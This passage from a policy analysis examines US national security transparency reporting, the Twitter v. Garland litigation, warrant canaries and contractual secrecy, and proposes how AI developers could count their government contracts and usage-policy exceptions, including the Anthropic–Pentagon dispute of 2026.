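### Whether the reports are worth having

It is hard to show that the reports have changed anyone's conduct. They haven't stopped the growth of surveillance. Google's content accounts rose more than sevenfold in the ten years after the second half of 2013, and the figures were public for nearly all of that time. The increase might have been faster without publication. The large companies all began to report within about a week of each other, so there is no obvious comparison group of similar companies that didn't report. A before-and-after study would also have to separate the reports' effect from the effects of the Snowden disclosures, the 2015 law and the spread of smartphones and cloud storage.

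The bands also reveal little about the companies' conduct. The ordinary tables show how often OpenAI and Anthropic handed over data, so customers can hold them to account. But the statutory formats have no line for demands that a company resisted or narrowed. Microsoft points out that receiving an order does not mean it disclosed anything, but its figures can't show how often it received an order and disclosed nothing.

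The stronger argument for the reports is that they rule things out. OpenAI's band for the second half of 2025 allows for at most 249 accounts, and the government had 349,823 section 702 targets that year. Even if each account belonged to a different target, OpenAI received demands about no more than 0.07 per cent of them in that half-year. The same calculation for Apple's content accounts in the first half of 2025 allows up to 22 per cent. So OpenAI's band, though it has never changed, is enough to show that the government was not using legal demands to the company as a major source of foreign intelligence in late 2025. Many users might have suspected that it was.

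The answer covers only demands made to OpenAI itself. If a business uses OpenAI's models through another company's cloud service, the demand may go to that company instead. The answer also leaves out data that intelligence agencies intercept without a demand, which no transparency report would count. IEEE Spectrum relayed this objection in 2014 from the *Guardian* reporter Spencer Ackerman, who noted that the National Security Agency also tapped companies' communications infrastructure under a presidential order, outside the FISA process.

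A more exact answer would be even better. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, reports "None" for every half-year from 2020 to mid-2025, so its users don't have to guess whether it received any requests.

An unchanged band also gives later readers a baseline. Apple's account figure was 0-249 in every half-year from the start of 2013 to the end of 2014. It then rose to 250-499, 1,000-1,249, 2,001-2,249, 4,750-4,999 and, in the first half of 2017, 9,005-9,249. The first four reports would have seemed dull when they came out, but they let readers date the start of the growth to within six months. An AI developer that waits until it has something interesting to report will have no earlier figures for readers to compare.

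## What a company may lawfully say beyond the permitted bands

A company that has received secret national security demands may not replace the permitted band with an exact number, a narrower range or a zero unless the government agrees. Twitter challenged that rule for almost ten years and lost. The courts accepted the government's argument that precise figures would help terrorists and foreign spies choose which services to use.

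### How an exact count could help an adversary

The government made this argument in detail in 2013, when Google and four other companies went to court. McCabe (2013), the acting head of the FBI's National Security Branch, provided its evidence in *Declaration of Andrew G. McCabe*. The government blacked out most of the paragraphs about harm before releasing the declaration. In one that remains, McCabe warned that adversaries would switch to services the government was not intercepting.

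The Department of Justice's *The United States' Opposition to the Companies' Motion to Strike* gives the rest of the reasoning. A low or zero count would show which services were safe, and a rise could show that the government had learned to collect from a new one. Other companies would then publish similar figures, which adversaries could combine into a full picture of the government's surveillance. An adversary who knew the government was watching a service might also use that service to spread false information.

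For a small company, a low count is weak evidence that a service is safe. Suppose that one user in 100,000 is an intelligence target. A service with 100,000 users would have one target on average and often none by chance, so an adversary could learn almost nothing from a zero. A service with 100 million users would have about 1,000 targets, so a zero there would suggest that the government couldn't collect from the service or had chosen not to. Even then, the figure would cover only the past. If targets moved to the service, the government could send it a demand the next day, and they would be protected only if the service was technically unable to comply.

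The permitted bands already reveal much of what an adversary would need to find the less closely watched company. For the first half of 2013, Apple reported 0-249 accounts and Yahoo reported at least 30,000, a difference that is clear without exact counts. The government accepted that risk in the 2014 settlement, so extra detail should be judged by how much more harm it would do.

A rise is also hard to interpret, because it may come from a new capability, one large investigation, growth in the number of users or, as with Microsoft's figure for 2016, a mistake. Large jumps are visible even in wide bands, so narrow bands matter for small changes, above all the change from zero to one. If a small messaging service with a single spy ring among its users reports one demand after years of reporting zero, the members of the ring can guess whom it concerns. This is the government's best argument,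 and it applies much more to small companies than to Google.

The government was right that other companies would follow. Two had sued in June 2013, and five had by September. But that argument could justify silencing any company, even if its own figures were harmless.

McCabe also explained that the government had been willing to let companies publish a single total for criminal and national security demands because thousands of ordinary criminal demands would hide both the arrival of FISA orders and any significant rise in them. Designers of other reporting schemes can combine categories in the same way, although readers learn little about the hidden category.

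### Why every first band starts at zero

In October 2014, a Department of Justice lawyer told the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, that a company in the lowest band could say publicly that it had received an NSL. A month later the department wrote to the court that this was wrong (Department of Justice, 2014). It explained that the lowest band starts at 0 instead of 1 so that a company using it doesn't confirm that it has received anything. The department accepted that a company reporting 1,000-1,999 NSLs does confirm that it has received some.

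The lowest band, 0-249, protects an investigation only if some companies that have received no demands report it too. Suppose 20 small providers publish reports, and 12 have received no demands. If all 12 write "None", a reader who knows that companies with no demands do this can tell that each of the eight companies reporting 0-249 has received at least one. If only six write "None", 14 companies report 0-249, and the reader can't tell which eight of them have received demands.

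### Twitter's draft report

Twitter wanted to publish more than the 2014 settlement allowed. On 1 April 2014 it sent the FBI a two-page draft covering July to December 2013 and asked which parts it could lawfully publish. According to the appeal court's opinion in *Twitter, Inc. v. Garland* (Bress, 2023), the draft was to give exact numbers, including any zeros. It was also to include separate bands of 100 for NSLs and FISA orders, and bands of 25 for the two combined, with all bands starting at 1.

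The table shows the difference for a hypothetical company that has received 12 NSLs, with and without FISA orders.

| Form of report | 12 NSLs, 6 FISA orders | 12 NSLs, no FISA orders |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement, Option One | 0-999 on every line | 0-999 on every line |
| Settlement, Option Two | 0-249 | 0-249 |
| Twitter, exact numbers | 12 and 6 | 12 and 0 |
| Twitter, separate bands | 1-99 and 1-99 | 1-99 and 0 |
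| Twitter, combined band | 1-24 | 1-24 |

Twitter's combined band would have been a tenth as wide as the settlement's, but its separate figures would have revealed more. They would have shown whether the company had received any FISA orders, which was what the government wanted to hide.

The FBI replied on 9 September 2014 that Twitter's draft contained classified information. It objected to specific numbers, to fractions and percentages, and to any breakdown by type of demand beyond what other companies could publish. But it allowed Twitter to say that the demands had affected only "an infinitesimally small percentage" of its active users.

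A company can probably be more precise than that by using the band itself. If it has 100 million users and reports 0-249 accounts, it can say that the number of accounts targeted was at most 0.00025 per cent of its number of users. Any reader could do the same calculation from the published figures.

### The case in the courts

Twitter sued in October 2014 and amended its complaint after Congress passed the 2015 law. The district judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, initially sided with Twitter. She applied strict scrutiny, the test courts normally use when the government restricts speech because of its content. Under that test, the government must show that the restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. She found the FBI's evidence insufficient and told the government to go ahead with security clearances for two of Twitter's outside lawyers.

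One of them, Lee Rubin, passed the background check, but the government still refused to show him the secret evidence because he had no "need to know" it. Attorney General William Barr then claimed the state secrets privilege over the material, and the FBI gave the judge a more detailed secret declaration. She indicated in June 2019 that the declaration had probably changed her mind, and she ruled for the government in April 2020.

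On 6 March 2023, the Ninth Circuit upheld her ruling. Twitter had asked for a test even stricter than strict scrutiny, and the government had asked for a weaker one. The judges applied strict scrutiny because their court had already used it for the gags on individual NSLs. Nobody disputed that national security was a compelling interest, so the decision depended on whether the limits were narrow enough.

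The FBI's public evidence came from Jay Tabb, who by then held McCabe's old post. He said that Twitter's figures would reveal small changes in collection over time, whether the government was collecting the contents of messages, and whether Twitter had received a particular type of demand. But Bress acknowledged that the court had relied "principally" on the secret material in judging how narrow the limits were. Twitter could not respond to that material, and the public can't assess it. The companies in the earlier case had raised the same problem in their *Reply in Support of Motion to Strike the Government's Ex Parte Response* (2013), complaining that the government wanted a constitutional question decided in a "factual vacuum".

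Judge Lawrence VanDyke agreed with the result but would have relied on the public evidence alone, because courts owe great deference to the government's factual judgements about national security. His approach would let readers see the grounds for a decision. It would also put the next company that sues at a disadvantage, because the government could win with less evidence.

VanDyke also answered a question that the 2013 case had left open, concluding that a gag on individual orders covers their total. He reasoned that a total reveals that the orders exist, and that Congress would have had no reason to permit bands if companies were already free to publish totals. The second argument is hard to rebut, but it depends on the 2015 law and so could not have been made against Google in 2013.

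### Why the court relaxed the rules on prior restraint

A prior restraint is an order that forbids speech before it takes place. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court set procedural rules for such restraints. The censor must go to court and prove that it may suppress the speech, any restraint before the ruling must be brief, and the court must decide promptly. Twitter argued that the FBI had to follow these rules.

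The Ninth Circuit held that *Freedman* didn't apply, because Twitter knew the numbers only through a confidential government process. The judges compared Twitter to a newspaper that obtains documents through a lawsuit and to a witness who learns of someone else's grand jury testimony. Courts may restrict what either publishes without following *Freedman*. In 2008, the Second Circuit had applied *Freedman* to gag orders on national security letters, though under an earlier version of the law.

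The Ninth Circuit added that Twitter had received much of this protection anyway. The government had to prove its case, Twitter had sued without apparent difficulty, and the judges thought the delay justified. The last point is unconvincing, because Twitter waited five months for the FBI's reply and more than eight years after that for the appeal ruling. By then the figures had little value as news. Information normally stays classified for ten years, though officials can extend that to 25, so Twitter might have been able to publish the 2013 figures almost as soon by waiting for their classification to expire as by winning its lawsuit.

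EFF called the decision part of a trend towards "prior restraint lite", in which the government can silence unwilling participants in its investigations. Announcing a later brief that asked the Supreme Court to intervene, EFF warned that the government could gag virtually anyone who dealt with an agency, including a witness to a crime. The American Civil Liberties Union had earlier joined EFF in asking the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case. Its lawyer Ashley Gorski said the court's reasoning could allow broad restrictions on what people say about their dealings with government (ACLU, 2023).

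The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Respondents in Opposition* (2023) answers a similar objection by arguing that the limits apply only to people already under a nondisclosure duty in a confidential national security investigation, not to an ordinary witness. That answers the example well, because the ruling created no new gags. The critics have a stronger argument about future laws, because if Congress attached a gag to demands for access to AI models, the government could cite this decision to avoid the *Freedman* rules.

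On 8 January 2024, the Supreme Court refused to hear the case brought by Twitter, by then X Corp., according to SCOTUSblog's *X Corp. v. Garland*. The refusal doesn't mean the Court agreed with the appeals court's ruling, and other appeals courts can still disagree with it. But the ruling binds federal district courts in California, where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

The same Department of Justice brief argued that the statute gives judges no workable standard for deciding when the government should agree to another form of report. A company refused an exception would therefore have little to argue in court except the constitutional arguments that Twitter lost.

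### Whether a company may say "none"

A company that has never received a secret demand may say so. It is not under a nondisclosure requirement, so it needs no permission from section 1874.

The government takes a different position on a company that has received one kind of demand but not another. If the company reports in format 2, it must give a band for all six lines, even where the true number is zero. Bress gives the example of a company with one FISA content order, three non-content orders and no NSLs. It would have to report 0-499 for each, and couldn't say it had received no NSLs.

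The law is less clear about a company that received an NSL years ago and nothing since. Reporting a zero for the latest half-year reveals nothing about the old letter, which is a good argument for allowing it. But the FBI resisted Twitter's request to report zeros for a particular period, and the ruling doesn't deal separately with a company that has received only old demands. Such a company should get legal advice before it writes "None", even if other companies do so.

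### Warrant canaries

A warrant canary is a statement, published regularly, that a company has received no secret demands. If the company receives one, it stops publishing the statement, and readers are meant to infer why.

The legal theory behind warrant canaries is that a gag order can stop a company from speaking but can't force it to publish a lie. Courts have given companies little guidance on this. An obvious weakness is that an agreed signal can disclose a demand as clearly as a sentence can. A judge who accepts that a total reveals the existence of individual orders may well think the same of a canary that a company stops publishing. The timing is also bad for the company, which takes this risk after it has received the demand and the gag order.

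Canaries are also hard to interpret in practice. In 2013 Apple stated that it had never received an order under section 215 of the PATRIOT Act, the business-records power. The sentence was missing from later reports, and commentators suspected an order. But Apple had by then started using the government's bands, and its lawyers might have removed the sentence for that reason. Reddit dropped a broader statement from its report for 2015, and its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said only that he had been advised not to comment. Readers could reasonably suspect a demand but couldn't tell what kind, since the old statement had covered NSLs, FISA orders and every other classified request.

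The email provider Riseup's canary shows how such statements can mislead. Riseup failed to renew it in late 2016, and many users feared that the government had gained broad access to the service. In February 2017 Riseup explained that it had complied with two sealed FBI warrants, both in extortion cases. The lapse had correctly signalled secret demands, but readers could not judge their scale.

A canary also works only once. If demands arrive at random and a company receives two a year on average, the canary has about a one-in-seven chance of lasting a year. Once it is gone, readers can't tell whether more demands have arrived, or how many. A canary suits a small service that expects no demands, but a company that expects a steady flow is better off using bands from the start.

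### Secrecy by agreement

Twitter never agreed to receive secret demands, whereas a government contractor usually agrees to secrecy as a condition of its contract, and courts have been more willing to enforce such agreements.

The leading case is *Snepp v. United States* (1980). Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, had promised not to publish anything about the agency without its approval. He then published a book about the fall of South Vietnam without submitting it for review. The Supreme Court enforced the agreement and made Snepp hand over his profits, even though the government did not argue that the book contained classified information. The Court treated the promise as a reasonable way to protect intelligence work and stressed the trust that his job involved.

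In *United States v. Aguilar* (1995), the Supreme Court said that restrictions on someone who has voluntarily accepted a duty of confidentiality need not meet the strict standards that protect unwilling members of the public. Twitter had accepted no such duty and still lost, so a contractor that breaks its promise of confidentiality should expect to have a weaker case.

In *McGehee v. Casey* (1983), however, a case about another former CIA officer, an appeals court held that the government has no legitimate interest in censoring unclassified material. Snepp was at fault for skipping the review. An officer who submits a manuscript can still challenge the agency's cuts.

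*Overbey v. Mayor of Baltimore* (2019), which did not involve an intelligence agency, went further. Ashley Overbey had settled a claim of police misconduct and promised not to discuss it. When she responded to comments online, the city kept half of her settlement money. The appeals court refused to enforce the promise because the public interest in hearing such allegations outweighed the city's reasons for silence. A developer could use the same argument against a clause whose only purpose was to spare an agency embarrassment, but the argument would be much weaker against a clause protecting classified work.

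The Supreme Court also held in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996) that the First Amendment can protect a contractor whose contract the government ends in retaliation for speech on matters of public concern. The Court left open whether a bidder for new work has the same protection, which matters to a developer that hopes to renew a contract.

Compelled and agreed secrecy can also both apply within a single company. McCabe confirmed that employees of all five companies who worked with the FBI on FISA matters had signed a standard form promising never to reveal classified information without authorisation. The U.S. Department of Justice argued that these agreements separately prohibited the disclosures the companies wanted to make. But the form binds the employee who signs it, and it covers only classified information, not a company's unclassified figures.

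### What follows for an AI developer

What a developer may say about its government contracts depends mainly on what it has signed. If a contract is unclassified and has no clause against disclosing it, the developer can include it in an exact count without asking anyone. If the contract's existence is classified, the government will probably treat even a total that includes it as classified, as it did with Twitter's. Section 1874 provides no permitted band for contracts. The best time to obtain a right to count the contract is before signing it, while the developer can still refuse the work.

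A developer's exceptions to its usage policy are partly its own information. The Supreme Court drew a similar distinction in *Butterworth v. Smith* (1990), one of the cases the Ninth Circuit relied on. It held that a grand jury witness could reveal his own testimony once the grand jury's term had ended, but left in place a ban on revealing what other witnesses had said. A developer could argue that a count of its decisions to relax its own rules is like the witness's own testimony, while the customer's plans belong to the customer. No court has tested that comparison, and it is weaker if the developer has signed a contract that makes all the terms confidential, because the witness had made no such promise. A count of overrides, where leaders rejected an internal reviewer's finding, is easier to defend if it reveals nothing about the contracts.

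What a developer may say about a model demand depends on the source of the secrecy. If a statute attaches a gag to the order, the developer is bound as Twitter was, but has no permitted bands to report in. If the developer has joined a voluntary testing programme, its agreement with the agency determines what it may publish. If there is neither a gag nor an agreement, the Twitter ruling supports the government much less, because the government argued in that case, and VanDyke agreed, that Twitter's duty of secrecy came from the surveillance statutes. An agency that simply marks a request "classified" would need another legal ground for silencing the developer, which it might find in the criminal laws on disclosing certain classified information or in the forms that the developer's staff have signed. The developer should therefore ask the agency to state in writing which law or agreement requires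 secrecy, and whether it covers the demand's existence or only its contents.

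## Counting government contracts

The largest agreements between AI developers and the US government are already public. A count published by the developers would mainly add information about smaller agreements, classified work and sales made through other companies. To produce this count, a developer has to check what its contracts allow it to disclose and then answer the surprisingly difficult question of what counts as one contract.

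### The Pentagon agreements of 2025 and 2026

In June 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced an agreement with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. It announced similar agreements with Anthropic, Google and xAI on 14 July. The four total $800 million only if the office exercises every option, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The companies compete for task orders, which are orders for work under a wider agreement, according to Washington Technology's *Pentagon awards multiple companies $200M contracts for AI tools* (2025). A company could therefore hold a $200 million agreement and receive far less.

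Anthropic described its award as a two-year "prototype other transaction agreement". Such agreements fall outside the standard federal procurement rules, as The Decoder's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI have landed Pentagon contracts* explains. They therefore contain the standard secrecy clauses only if the two sides write them in.

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted to use the companies' models on its classified networks. OpenAI agreed on 27 February and published a post about the deal the next day, and Google and xAI also reached agreements, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*. Anthropic refused to sign because of a dispute over usage terms. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth banned the government from using Anthropic's services, but a federal judge overturned the ban in August.

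OpenAI's deal was an amendment to its 2025 agreement. A report that counted only agreements would have shown one before the amendment and one after it, so readers would have missed what was probably the most important change in the company's government work that year.

### What the released documents show

The Intercept, a US news site, sued under the Freedom of Information Act to obtain the four 2025 agreements. By September 2026, about 14 months after the companies signed, the government had released more than 400 pages on the agreements and their later amendments.

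The pages show that the companies promised much more than software. All four agreed to exchange information with the Pentagon, which could give them test datasets and briefings on military operations and threats. The companies would brief the Pentagon on how their models perform and what future models might do, forecast the risks of their own products, and take part in simulated scenarios with military staff. Google agreed to report on adversaries' AI tactics and to run seminars on responsible AI. Under the February 2026 amendment, OpenAI engineers can work inside combatant commands, the headquarters that run US military operations.

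The government blacked out the description of every product and service added after the first version of the list, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. It also blacked out the entire "System Oversight" section of OpenAI's amendment. The Intercept found no such section in the pages on Google and xAI. But the government had not yet released those companies' agreements for classified networks, so the comparison may be unfair to them.

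One disputed document described models for national security work with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that they would rarely turn down a request. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that a Justice Department lawyer confirmed this was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later. OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft and that the signed agreement doesn't contain the phrase. The lawyer promised the correct document but gave no date. The February amendment has a section with the same heading, but the government redacted all of its text, so outsiders can't settle the question.

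A count would not have revealed any of these terms, but it could have come out much sooner, and it would help people who request documents. The Intercept knew what to ask for because the Pentagon had announced the four agreements. If a developer reported 30 government agreements and public records showed only 12, a journalist would know to ask about the other 18.

### What the spending databases miss

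USAspending.gov, the federal government's public spending database, lists awards by recipient, agency and amount. It is the obvious place to check a developer's count, but it has large gaps.

Public contract totals leave out classified awards. Federal agencies committed a record $808 billion to unclassified contracts in the 2025 fiscal year, including $521 billion from the Defense Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Defense Contracts’ 9% Rise in FY25 Fueled New Government Record* (2026). The public has no comparable figure for classified contracts. The Defense Department also delays its data by 90 days for national security reasons, so the figures for the year to September 2025 arrived only in January 2026. *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026) adds that military bodies with intelligence missions may classify some or all of their AI spending, and that the military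 keeps its inventories of AI projects secret.

Sales through other companies are even harder to trace. Toh and Ayoub report that the military gets Anthropic's model through systems run by Amazon and Palantir, a data analytics company. The database would normally list Palantir or Amazon as the recipient of such an award. In another case, a team led by the software company Applied Intuition plans to use an OpenAI model to translate commanders' spoken orders into instructions for drone swarms. Federal rules require contractors to report their larger direct subcontracts, but not long-term supply arrangements that serve several contracts. A cloud company's deal to resell a model could easily fall under that exception.

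Even direct sales can be hard to find. A search has to include subsidiaries, because Google's 2025 award went to its subsidiary Google Public Sector, as announced by Kelly (2025), a vice president there. Procurement records also list other transaction agreements separately from ordinary contracts, so a search for contracts alone could miss all four of the Pentagon's agreements. According to Mathews (2025), xAI has put its products on the General Services Administration schedule, a catalogue from which agencies can order at agreed prices. The listing allows agencies to buy the products but doesn't show that any have.

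### The transparency index's question about government use

Academic researchers have already asked developers about their government contracts. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 indicators, each worth one point. A developer earns the "government use" point by disclosing the five largest government contracts for use of its main model, ranked by value. A developer may leave out a contract if it has agreed to keep the contract's existence confidential.

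IBM earned the point without naming any contracts. Stanford CRFM's *IBM Transparency Report* records that the scorers accepted IBM's explanation that it couldn't share details of government customers without their consent. Anthropic scored zero. Its entry in Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* reads "We cannot disclose this information", followed by links to Anthropic's announcements about work with the US and British governments.

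OpenAI must also have scored zero, because Wan and colleagues name only two indicators on which it did better than Anthropic, and this isn't one of them. xAI scored zero on all seven indicators in the group that includes this one. So at least three of the four companies with Pentagon agreements scored zero on this indicator.

IBM got its odd result because the researchers generally gave credit when a company explained clearly that a contract prevented it from answering. This is a fair way to measure candour, but the point IBM earned doesn't show how governments use its models. Even a full answer would be limited, because a developer with five government contracts and a developer with 500 would both list five, and the second wouldn't have to mention that it had left any out. A total would show this difference without naming any customer, which was the obstacle IBM gave.

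### What may forbid a published total

Four kinds of restriction may apply to a contract. The table shows whether each one prevents a developer from counting the contract in a total that gives no names, values or descriptions.

| Restriction | Does it bar a bare total? | Who can give permission |
|---|---|---|
| Security classification guidance | Yes, if a counted contract's existence is classified | The agency official responsible for the classification |
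| Public-release rules for cleared contractors | Not unless the customer adds a prohibition | The contracting agency, through the office named in the contract's security form |
| Defense Department disclosure clause | Possibly, if a counted contract is not yet public | The contracting officer, in writing |
| Commercial confidentiality | Rarely | The developer for its own information, otherwise the customer or reseller |

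For a classified contract, the customer agency fills in a standard security form, DD Form 254, and usually attaches or cites a guide to which facts are classified. The guide may classify only technical details and leave the developer free to acknowledge the work, as OpenAI did in February 2026. If it classifies the relationship between the company and the agency, the contract's existence is secret, and an exact total could reveal it. For example, if public records show 14 agreements and the developer reports 15, readers could infer that there is an undisclosed contract. The contracting officer can forward a request to include such a contract in the total, but cannot declassify it.

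The developer can leave any contract whose existence is classified out of the total and include a note saying so. The note would need to appear in every report from the start, whether or not the developer has such a contract, because adding it later would suggest that the developer had signed one.

The National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual, now a federal regulation, forbids companies with security clearances to publish even unclassified information about a classified contract without the agency's approval. But unless the agency specifically prohibits it, a contractor may reveal without approval that it has received a contract, the general subject (if that isn't classified) and usually the total dollar amount. A developer that may announce a contract should also be able to include it in a published total.

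The Defense Department's standard disclosure clause, 252.204-7000, is broader. It covers unclassified information about any part of the contract or any related programme, and has no general exemption for the fact that the contract exists. It does exempt information already in the public domain, so a developer can safely count contracts that the department has announced or that appear in the spending database. For an unannounced contract, a strict contracting officer could object even to a total. The developer has to request approval at least ten business days before publication. A subcontractor has to send its request through the main contractor, so a developer whose model reaches the Army through Palantir might need Palantir's help to get permission.

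The department includes the clause only in defence contracts where the contractor will handle or produce unclassified information that may be too sensitive to publish. The clause does not automatically apply to other transaction agreements like those of 2025, where what can be made public depends on each agreement's own terms.

Commercial confidentiality is the weakest reason for refusing to publish a total. It normally protects prices, technical methods and customers' names, none of which a total reveals. A few agreements are so confidential that even their existence is secret, and the developer then needs the other party's consent to disclose them. If the secret belongs to the developer, the developer can choose to publish it. Companies could likewise release some of the passages redacted in The Intercept's documents, if the government withheld them only to protect the company's business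 information and the company's agreement doesn't forbid release.

### Agreement, order, agency or deployment

A developer can count government contracts in at least four ways. An agreement is the signed document that sets the terms. A task order is a purchase under an agreement. An end-user agency is a government body whose staff use the model, regardless of who sold it to them. A deployment is a separate installation or set of accounts.

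Suppose a developer signs one agreement that sets its prices for federal agencies, and two resellers take the orders. The Army, the Navy, the FBI and NASA buy from the first reseller. The FBI, NASA and the Census Bureau buy from the second. Each purchase is a single annual order that creates a separate deployment. The developer could truthfully report 1 agreement, 5 agencies or 7 deployments. (It could also reach 7 by adding the five agencies to the two resellers, but that would be a mistake, because it would count the same sales at two stages.)

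The next table shows what happens to each count if one thing changes.

| | Agreements | Orders in the year | Agencies | Deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position | 1 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| All buyers switch to quarterly orders | 1 | 28 | 5 | 7 |
| Each agency signs its own agreement | 5 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| The Army adds a classified network by amendment | 1 | 7 | 5 | 8 |

Orders are the worst unit, because a change in billing can quadruple the count without any change in how the model is used. Agreements are not much better. Toh and Ayoub note that in 2025 the Army combined 75 contracts with Palantir into one agreement worth up to $10 billion over ten years. A count of agreements would have fallen by 74, even though the relationship became closer.

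The number of deployments is closest to what most readers want to know, and it is the only count that reflects the Army's new classified network. But there is no agreed definition of a deployment. If the Army runs a model in a chatbot, a logistics tool and an intelligence system on the same network, a developer could call that one deployment or three. Two developers with identical business could therefore publish very different numbers, and a developer could lower its number by grouping more uses into each deployment.

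The number of agencies is the best main figure. It is hard to manipulate, doesn't depend on how the paperwork is organised, and is easy to understand. Its main weakness is that an agency with 50 users counts as much as one with 500,000.

### A counting rule

A workable rule would be to count each government agency once if, on the last day of the half-year, it had access to the developer's models under an agreement made for government use, whether it bought access directly, bought it through another company or received it free. In the example, this gives a count of 5. The developer should also publish the number of agreements, which is 1 in the example, because outsiders can compare it with the spending database.

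The rule uses a single date because a contract continues over time, whereas a national security letter arrives on a particular day. A two-year agreement signed in mid-July 2025 would appear in four half-yearly reports under this rule, but in five if the developer counted agreements in force at any time during the period. Either way, adding the reports together would count the same agreement more than once. Readers could add up a separate figure for agencies that gained access during each period.

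The rule also needs to define "agency." If the developer counted whole departments, the Army and the Navy would both fall under the Defense Department, and the five agencies in the example would become four. A developer could then expand from one military service to all of them without changing its count. Federal spending data already list bodies such as the Army and the FBI within their departments, so a developer can use that list instead of inventing its own.

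A developer that sells through resellers may not know who the final users are. If the two resellers in the example tell the developer only that they serve 4 and 3 agencies, it can't tell how many agencies they share, so the true total could be anything from 4 to 7. The developer needs the agencies' names, given in confidence, to arrive at the correct count of 5. It can ask for them when it negotiates or renews a reseller agreement. Until it has them, it should publish the range and name the sales channels whose final users it doesn't know.

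A report should have a separate line for agencies that use a model only through another company's product, to keep uncertain figures out of the main count. For example, if the military uses Claude inside a Palantir system, Anthropic may know that the Defense Department is a customer but not which commands use the model.

The count should exclude officials who use ordinary consumer accounts, because they are not using the model under a government agreement. It should also exclude memoranda of understanding that give nobody access, and agencies that only test a model's safety, which belong in the count of model demands. Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, should warn readers that the count will miss much government use. IBM noted in its response to the transparency index that any government can use its Granite models without a contract.

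### Value, agency type and classification level

If a developer adds only one further column, it should be the type of agency. Five civilian science agencies raise very different concerns from five intelligence agencies, which a total of five would not show. Five types would be enough: defence and intelligence, law enforcement, other federal, state and local, and foreign. Combining defence and intelligence makes it harder to identify an intelligence customer. The developer has to place each agency in one type and publish the list, because some agencies fit two, such as the FBI, which does both police and intelligence work.

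Reporting contract value would correct the count's main weakness by giving some idea of scale. The usual figure, the ceiling, is a poor measure. According to Toh and Ayoub, the Army's 2018 contract with Microsoft for AI headsets had a ceiling of $22 billion, but it produced no effective prototype and the Army later gave the work to the weapons maker Anduril. They also report that the Pentagon had awarded only $1 billion under a cloud computing contract worth up to $9 billion. A developer should instead report the amount it billed during the half-year. It should give one total for all agencies so that competitors can't work out individual prices.

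Contract values can also understate use. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies access for $1, so an agency with thousands of users might add almost nothing to the total. The share of all queries that comes from government users would be a better measure. The transparency index's sample answer to a question about business customers includes such a figure. But developers can't always see usage on customers' own systems, especially on classified networks.

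A column for classification level should show how many agencies use the model on a classified network. It would have recorded OpenAI's February 2026 amendment, which a count of agreements would have missed. The column must not be used to count contracts whose existence is secret, because any number above zero would reveal that such contracts exist. It should include an agency only if the developer is allowed to acknowledge that agency's classified use.

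The developer should publish these columns as separate totals. If it divided the five agencies in the example by both type and classification level, at least five of the ten cells would be empty. Most of the rest would probably contain a single agency, which a well-informed reader could often name.

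## Counting exceptions to usage policies

A count of agencies doesn't show what those agencies may do with a developer's models. One agency may follow the same usage policy as any business customer, while another has a contract that permits things the policy forbids. A developer could publish the number of these exceptions, but a simple count would favour the developer with the loosest rules, because it would need the fewest exceptions.

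### Anthropic's exceptions

In 2024 Anthropic began offering two Claude models to US intelligence agencies through Amazon's cloud. At the same time, it announced that it had written contractual exceptions to its usage policy for "carefully selected government agencies". The exceptions allowed these agencies to use Claude for legally authorised foreign intelligence analysis, such as identifying covert influence campaigns or giving early warning of military activity. The bans on disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons still applied.

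An intelligence agency would need an exception to Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which forbids customers to track people without their consent through their communications, movements or associations. Such tracking is a large part of an intelligence analyst's job. Under the policy, Anthropic may sign a contract with a government customer to "tailor use restrictions to that customer's public mission and legal authorities" if it judges the remaining restrictions and safeguards adequate.

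Neither the announcement nor the policy gives the number of exceptions or names an agency. The standing clause also makes exceptions harder to count. Because the policy allows tailored terms, a developer could argue that a tailored contract complies with it and so isn't an exception.

More detail came out in a lawsuit. By January 2026, the terms for Pentagon work permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The terms had always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic appears to have loosened its terms on offensive cyber operations since 2024, unless it never regarded authorised military operations as "malicious".

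The companies that supply Claude to the Pentagon agreed to one set of terms, which permitted at least three kinds of use by an undisclosed number of agencies. Anthropic could have reported one exception, three, or many more, depending on whether it counted sets of terms, kinds of use, or agencies.

The order also explains that these terms are only a contractual limit. Anthropic can't enforce them technically on the Pentagon's systems or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model. A count of exceptions therefore shows how many permissions a developer has granted, but not whether an agency used them or obeyed the remaining bans.

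### The Pentagon's demand for "any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every usage restriction and permit all lawful uses. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth instructed officials to put "any lawful use" terms into all of the department's contracts for AI services.

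Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept the bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough to run autonomous weapons and that lawmakers hadn't anticipated what AI could do when they wrote existing surveillance law. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers that an adversary might use to sabotage military systems. He also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to provide its services without the restrictions.

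Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

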